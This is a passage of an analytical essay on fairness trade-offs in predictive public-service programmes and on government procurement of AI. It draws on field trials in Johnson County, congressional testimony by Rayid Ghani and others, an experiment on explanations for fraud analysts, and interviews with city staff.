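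The evidence on harder-to-predict groups is clearer. When Goethals and colleagues added random noise to the disadvantaged group's records in a dataset on income, the loss of accuracy from equalizing recall rose steeply. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that this loss has no upper limit. If the model can barely distinguish people who need a place from those who don't in one group, equalizing recall means giving that group most of the places, and the model fills them almost at random. Where the outcome is rare, nearly all those places go to people who do not need them.

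They propose a weaker standard. For each group, the agency works out how many people in need it could find if every place went to that group, and then selects people so that each group reaches the same fraction of its own maximum. With two groups, the programme is guaranteed to find at least half as many people in need as it would with no fairness rule, and the usual loss could be much smaller. But the standard sets a lower target for a group with poor records, and the records may be poor because agencies have neglected that group.

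Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, found that Johnson County's model ranked people about equally well in each racial group near the top of the list. In the middle and lower ranges, it did worse for Black people than for white and Hispanic people. Quotas that barely reduced accuracy for 500 places could therefore reduce it more if the county greatly expanded its outreach.

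### The field trials

All these fairness results come from historical data. Two of the programmes also had field trials, but neither tested the quotas. In San Jose, a four-month trial in 2017 confirmed the accuracy of a model that, on past records, had 30% higher precision than the city's own system for ranking properties.

In the more ambitious Johnson County trial, the researchers randomly assigned people with a past jail booking and a history of mental health needs to an outreach group or a control group. Each month from May 2019 to January 2020, they gave the county's crisis team 100 names from the outreach group: 40 from near the top of the risk ranking, 40 from the middle and 20 from the bottom two-fifths. They wanted to know whether outreach worked best for the people most likely to return to jail, since those people's needs might be too great for a phone call and a visit to help.

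The effects were largest in the top tier. Outreach raised the share of that tier using the county's mental health services by 10.8 percentage points, from 16% in the control group (p = 0.002). The effect on jail is much less certain. Bookings fell by 3.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41), and time in jail fell by about 12 days from an average of 44 (p = 0.08). Because of the pandemic, monthly bookings in the county fell by about 40% and letters replaced home visits, so the trial had less chance of detecting an effect.

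The predictions were less accurate in the trial than the historical tests suggested. On past data, 82 of the 100 highest-ranked people had a new booking within a year, compared with 51% of the top tier's control group in the trial. The pandemic probably explains part of this gap. The trial also limited how often one person could appear, so later lists would have included lower-ranked people. The size of the trial is unclear because the text gives 3,221 participants, but the group sizes in the table add up to 1,523.

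Rodolfa and colleagues planned to add the fairness correction when the county put the system into regular use. The county has since piloted its predictive outreach for people at risk of overdose or suicide, according to Policy Research Associates' *Data-Driven Early Intervention*.

A different outreach programme in the same county offers stronger evidence that contact can keep people out of jail. It relies on a screening questionnaire at the jail rather than the model. Batistich, Evans and Phillips, in *Reducing Re-Arrests Through Light Touch Mental Health Outreach*, compared county residents with non-residents, whom the programme did not cover. Among people who screened positive for serious mental illness, the share booked again within 60 days fell by 7.8 percentage points more for residents than for non-residents. The effect was larger for people with severe symptoms who had never had mental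 health care. This difference matters for fairness because equal recall gives people who would return to jail an equal chance of outreach, but some of them may benefit far more than others.

### Who loses a place

Making recall equal leaves some people worse off even when precision does not change. In the first version of the worked example, 12 people in need in group A lose help they would otherwise have received. Critics call this levelling down when it harms one group without helping another.

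Goethals and colleagues argue that the charge of levelling down does not apply when the number of places is fixed and the programme fills all of them. If the agency wants the worst-served group to do as well as possible, it will keep moving places to the group with the lowest recall until recall is equal. Leaving places empty to make the figures match would be levelling down. The argument is valid, but it assumes that the worst-served group should come first. An agency that wanted to help as many people in need as possible would object to the second version of the example, in which 18 people lose help so that nine can gain it.

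Adding places would avoid the conflict. The hypothetical programme would need 30 extra places to raise group B's recall to 36% without dropping anyone from group A if 60% of the people it added were in need, and 60 extra places if only 30% were. Los Angeles officials faced the same choice when they considered expanding to 218 or 228 places.

### Legal objections

Racial quotas are also open to legal challenge in the United States. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because few minority candidates had scored high enough. In the Los Angeles paper, Rodolfa and colleagues describe the debate over what the ruling means for algorithms. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his co-authors conclude that algorithms should be designed for fairness in advance, since correcting results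 afterwards may be unlawful. The legal scholar Jason Bent argues that the law allows some race-aware corrections. Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, would judge algorithms by whether they leave racial minorities better or worse off overall.

That debate predates the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling probably makes racial quotas harder for a public agency to defend, although a court might treat an offer of mental health care differently from a university place.

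The objection applies to only some of the group's results. The San Jose correction used neighbourhood income and the DonorsChoose correction used school poverty, and US courts are far more tolerant of both than of race. The objection is a serious problem for Johnson County and Los Angeles, and a more sophisticated method may not solve it. Rodolfa and colleagues showed in the four-setting study that two published alternatives amount to group-specific thresholds when the agency knows which group each person belongs to. If the agency expanded the programme, nobody would lose a place because of race, but the agency would still be using race to decide who got the new places.

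## Buying AI for government: the testimony to Congress

An agency can correct unequal selection only if it can see the model's scores and change how staff use them. Many agencies buy their models from vendors, so whether they can do this depends on the contract. Senator Gary Peters, who chaired the 2023 hearing where Ghani testified, said federal agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Ghani's advice on these purchases built on testimony he gave in February 2020 to a House task force on AI in financial services.

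### Fair outcomes as well as fair algorithms

Ghani (2020), in *Equitable Algorithms*, told the task force that a fair algorithm does not guarantee a fair result. Staff may act on its recommendations unevenly, or the help they offer may work better for some people than for others. He gave the example of a model that picks people for treatment to prevent diabetes. If the treatment works much better for people with a certain genetic background, the programme could widen the gap in diabetes rates even though the model is unbiased. A suitable plan for intervention might also make up for a biased model, and he cited the Los Angeles project as an example.

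He therefore wanted regulators to check outcomes. US lending rules mostly restrict what goes into a decision, for example by forbidding lenders to use race. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, also criticised this approach because ZIP codes can stand in for race, according to the transcript in the House Financial Services Committee's *Equitable Algorithms* (2021).

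Ghani recommended giving this work to existing bodies, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Food and Drug Administration, rather than to a new AI agency. By 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were instead proposing a single body that would license new AI models. Ghani's approach makes sense for lending or medicine, where the regulator can already recognize a bad outcome, but it is weaker for a general-purpose model that no single regulator covers.

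The House witnesses also disagreed about the trade-offs of fairness. Kearns said that a fairness constraint would "inevitably come at a cost to overall accuracy". Ghani replied that a lender's profits might not fall, because lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Both can be right, because a constraint can't raise the best achievable accuracy on a fixed set of records, but those records leave out the people lenders turned away, some of whom may be good customers. Neither man offered data. Ghani's group released its study of four programmes later that year.

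### Settling the problem and the values

In the Senate, Ghani in effect described a sequence of steps for agencies buying AI. The agency defines the problem, decides with the people affected which mistakes matter most, asks vendors for evidence, runs a trial, and then monitors the system until renewing or retiring it.

Ghani argued that when an employment office wants software to match unemployed people with training courses, most of its requirements have little to do with AI. The office needs to know whether more people will find work, whether existing gaps in employment will persist, and whether the system will help counsellors and job-seekers.

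Next the agency puts a cost on each kind of mistake. Ghani's example was lending, and a little arithmetic shows why the numbers matter. Let p be the chance that an applicant defaults, D the cost of a default, and R the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid. Lending has an expected cost of p × D and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R, so the lender should refuse when

p > R ÷ (R + D)

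If lending to someone who defaults costs as much as refusing someone who would have repaid, the lender refuses anyone with more than a 50% chance of default. If a default costs five times as much, the cut-off drops to 17%. A vendor who picks the ratio therefore decides who gets a loan. In a programme with a fixed number of places, the ratio does not change the cut-off, but it still affects which fairness measure to use.

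Ghani complained that developers usually make these choices by default. He wanted every request for proposals (RFP) to include an opening phase in which developers, the staff who will use the system and the community it affects agree on its goals. Bill Foster, who chaired the House task force, thought it "ambitious" to assemble groups that knew enough about the technical details. Ghani's written testimony suggests making this easier by showing people preliminary results under several definitions of fairness instead of asking them to choose in the abstract. His group did this with officials in Los Angeles, but neither testimony gives an example of an agency doing it as part of a purchase.

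### What to ask the vendor

Ghani proposed a common RFP template under which vendors would have to tell the agency:

- how they built the system and what they designed it to optimise
- what tests they ran to check that it does this
- which types of people it works for and which it fails
- how long the trials lasted and how its effectiveness changed over time
- what risks it carries and how they plan to reduce them
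- what extra data, such as race or income, the agency must collect to measure fairness
- how to compare it with the human decisions it would support or replace
- how it explains decisions, so that people can challenge them
- how they will keep improving it

These are good questions, but the template sets no minimum standard for the answers. A vendor could answer all nine honestly and still offer a poor system, so the agency has to decide beforehand what counts as good enough.

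Ghani also listed contract terms that cause trouble later. Some agencies lock themselves into long contracts they don't need. Others find they cannot add new data, export their own data to another system, connect the product to software that other agencies use, or adapt it when their needs change. Scaling up or customising a system may carry hidden charges.

The last trap on Ghani's list is measuring the software and ignoring its purpose. Years earlier he had worked with police departments on early intervention systems, which flag officers at risk of using unjustified force. The requests for proposals he saw for such systems covered uptime (the share of time the system is running) and whether people could log in, but not whether police shootings fell.

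A vendor controls uptime, but not whether a department retrains the officers its system flags. In many departments, unjustified shootings are also too rare for a year or two of figures to show a change. A workable contract would probably need intermediate measures, such as how many flagged officers had a history of serious complaints and how many received training or counselling. Ghani's point still holds, because a system could meet every uptime target without preventing any harm.

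### The 80-20 answer

Peters asked whether agencies could share one set of requirements. Ghani guessed that they could standardise about 80%, including the questions to vendors, the method for validating a system, and the rules on moving data in and out. The other 20%, which may well take most of the work, covers values that depend on the programme. For instance, an agency has to decide whether a service exists mainly to improve lives or to save money, and who settles conflicts between the two.

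Senator James Lankford asked the witnesses for a concise definition of responsible use of AI. After a long pause, Devaki Raj, who had run the computer-vision start-up CrowdAI, said it meant that everyone could benefit equally. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford said it varied with the use. Ghani did not answer, but his 80-20 split implies that he would agree with Li. Lankford then asked who sets the definition for each use. Ghani said little in his testimony about how to resolve a dispute if a policymaker disliked a community group's answer.

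### Trials, monitoring and expiry

Ghani wanted a trial before deployment to show that a system achieves its original goals. A trial can catch problems like the one Raj encountered at CrowdAI, which built a model to find remote airstrips used for drug trafficking in South America. The model found all of the airstrips (perfect recall) but also flagged so many dirt roads (poor precision) that it hampered the analysts. Raj advised agencies to prepare their own test data before inviting bids, so that they can compare models before buying one.

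Raj also wanted contracts to pay for retraining. CrowdAI's wildfire-mapping models worked very well in the forests of northern California but needed retraining when the fires shifted to urban areas in the south. Vendors earn money from these clauses, but an agency that leaves them out may end up with a model that no longer fits its work.

William Roberts, a former head of acquisition at the Defense Department's Joint AI Center, focused more on the people who write the contracts. He asked for mandatory AI training for all acquisition staff, covering the technology, the market and contract law. He also wanted civilian agencies to have more of the Pentagon's contracting powers, such as "other transactions", which are agreements outside the standard purchasing rules. Ghani also asked for training, and preferred teaching staff in each department rather than relying on a central team that would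 have to learn every agency's work.

Roberts summed up his approach as "Contract fast. Iterate often. Fail early." Under it, an agency would buy in short phases, measure the results and stop if they are poor. This is in tension with Ghani's plan to settle the goals at the start, since Roberts wanted contracts based on results instead of fixed requirements. An agency could combine the two by fixing the outcome it wants and leaving the technical design open. Roberts also warned that vague terms on responsible use are meaningless and that very strict ones drive good companies away.

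Ghani said the agency should keep auditing the system after deployment. It would check whether the system's values are the right ones, whether the vendor built the system to serve them, how staff change their decisions when they see its output, and what happens to people as a result. Aequitas covers only part of this, because it measures the model's predictions or selections. He also called for standards on when a system should "expire" and how an agency could renew it, but he did not suggest any. A fixed end date would at least force the agency to test the system again before paying to keep using it.

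### Recourse and explanations

Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to disclose that AI is making decisions about people. Ghani said yes, but thought it more important that people have recourse. He cited as a model the adverse action notice in lending, which requires a bank that refuses a loan to say why. He said the applicant can then fix the problem and get the loan, though the law doesn't oblige the bank to lend later.

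The idea of recourse is also harder to apply to the programmes Ghani's group works with. A family that doesn't get a lead inspection may never learn that a model ranked it. Its place on the list depends on other families' scores as well as its own, and it cannot change the age of its house. For such a family, recourse would have to mean a way to ask for an inspection or correct a wrong record.

Recourse requires explanations, and vendors often promise that explanations will help staff too. Ghani's group tested that promise in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022). Three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases that were hard for a retailer's model to classify. They reviewed 500 transactions under each of three conditions: first with only the transaction data, then with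 the model's risk score as well, and then with an added explanation listing the six features that had most affected the score. The researchers measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, because approving a fraud costs the retailer more than blocking a genuine sale.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per decision | Sent to a senior analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 5.9% |
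| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 2.2% |
| Score and explanation (three methods) | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 seconds | 2.6–3.2% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 1.2% |

The score made the analysts faster. Much of the time saved came from referring fewer cases to a senior colleague, since the researchers counted each referral as ten minutes. Explanations slowed the analysts down again and did not significantly change the revenue lost. Randomly chosen features did no worse than real explanations, yet the analysts felt more confident with the real ones. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with one of the explanation methods.

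An earlier study with the same analysts had found that explanations improved accuracy, but half the transactions in that study were fraudulent, compared with a true share of 15%. The newer experiment is more realistic, but it had only three participants, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could account for some of the gain in speed. It did not test whether explanations help a person challenge a decision. The lesson for buyers is that staff may like a feature in a demonstration even if it does not improve their work.

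### Government power and delay

Two participants in the Senate hearing thought better purchasing would not address the main danger. Senator Rand Paul said that federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove lawful speech, and that AI would let them do it far more efficiently. Michael Shellenberger, a journalist, wanted strict oversight of government-funded tools for moderating content. Both relied on an appeals court ruling against the Biden administration. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

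Their objection exposes a gap in Ghani's advice, whether or not they are right about that case. An agency could follow every step he recommends and still buy a well-tested tool for a purpose it should not pursue. Only his audit of values might prevent this, and an agency that works in secret can choose who takes part in the audit. Paul complained that the Pentagon's research agency would not give unclassified documents even to him.

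Other critics think the rules are already too demanding. In the transcript of the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Bhavin Shah, who runs the AI company Moveworks, said the company had spent three and a half years and over $8.5 million preparing for FedRAMP, the federal security review for cloud software. Linda Miller, co-founder of a fraud-detection company, cited a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that federal law and guidance contained almost 25 AI requirements. She feared these had slowed adoption and proposed supervised trials that suspend some of the rules.

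Both witnesses sell to governments, and Shah's figures concern security, not fairness. Still, nine more questions would add to the cost of bidding, which would burden small firms most. Shah, like Ghani, criticised multi-year contracts, which he said favour large incumbents. The security expert Bruce Schneier warned the same committee that officials were feeding sensitive federal data to AI systems with poor safeguards. Agencies do get some high-stakes systems through the existing process. In *Congress hears of rewards, security risks of government use of AI*, Gross (2025) mentions one that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to help predict suicide risk.

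### How cities buy AI

The best evidence on Ghani's advice comes from other researchers at Carnegie Mellon and their co-authors. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build their own AI. The researchers found the cities through professional contacts, and most interviewees worked for large or medium-sized cities, so smaller places may well be worse prepared.

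Much of what they heard supports Ghani. Vendors often left out basic facts unless someone asked. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give false answers. Another city, struggling to reach its vendor, discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. Some employees did not know what to ask, a problem that a common template would address. Several cities had begun to use a template from the GovAI Coalition, a group of local governments. Its questions about training data, testing and fairness are much like Ghani's. Most of these cities planned to pick out the items they considered most important.

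The interviews also show a gap in his plan, which relies heavily on the RFP even though cities often acquire AI without one. Staff can use a free tool or buy a cheap one with a government purchasing card, and a city can accept a donated system or join another government's contract. One city's pilot of generative AI cost $5. In such cases officials often accept the vendor's standard terms, and the IT department may not know about the purchase.

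It was also difficult for cities to try a vendor's system before committing to it, because they had to sign a contract before they could use it. Three employees regretted terms they had agreed to before the harm appeared. A short pilot contract with a right to withdraw, similar to what Roberts suggested, would help. Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review that could also cover free and cheap tools. Such a review works best where every purchase passes through one central system, which few of the cities had.

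### Federal rules and general-purpose assistants

Congress was slow to act on the ideas from the Senate hearing. In 2024 Peters and Senator Thom Tillis introduced the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have required agencies to classify AI uses by risk and write privacy and civil rights terms into contracts. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The White House budget office issued a memorandum on buying AI in 2024 and replaced it in April 2025. In the newer version, the office told agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor and keep their data portable, as Ghani had advised. Many others had given the same advice, so this does not show that he influenced the memorandum.

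Johnson and colleagues note that the administration revoked the Biden-era memorandum on how agencies use AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told the House Oversight Committee that the administration's new guidance asked agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach".

Ghani's first recommendation in 2023 was to buy AI for specific uses. He told the senators that AI "is not Microsoft Office". Since then, agencies have started buying assistants that closely resemble office software. Moveworks sells an assistant that answers personnel questions, fixes computer problems and books leave, and its customers include Scottsdale and Durham County. Johnson and colleagues cite research on government staff using tools such as ChatGPT in child welfare cases. Staff may soon use an assistant their agency bought for drafting emails to summarise a family's file.

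An executive order of July 2025 moved further from Ghani's approach. It required federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order set the same values for every use, whereas Ghani wanted each programme to set its own.

Ghani's advice can still work if agencies apply it to uses instead of products. Anyone could use an AI assistant for routine drafting, but a department that wanted it to help decide who gets a service would first have to define the goal, test the assistant on past cases and plan for appeals. Much of the work would then shift from the vendor to the agency. A vendor can't say for whom its assistant works badly in a task it has never tested, so the agency's staff would have to find out.
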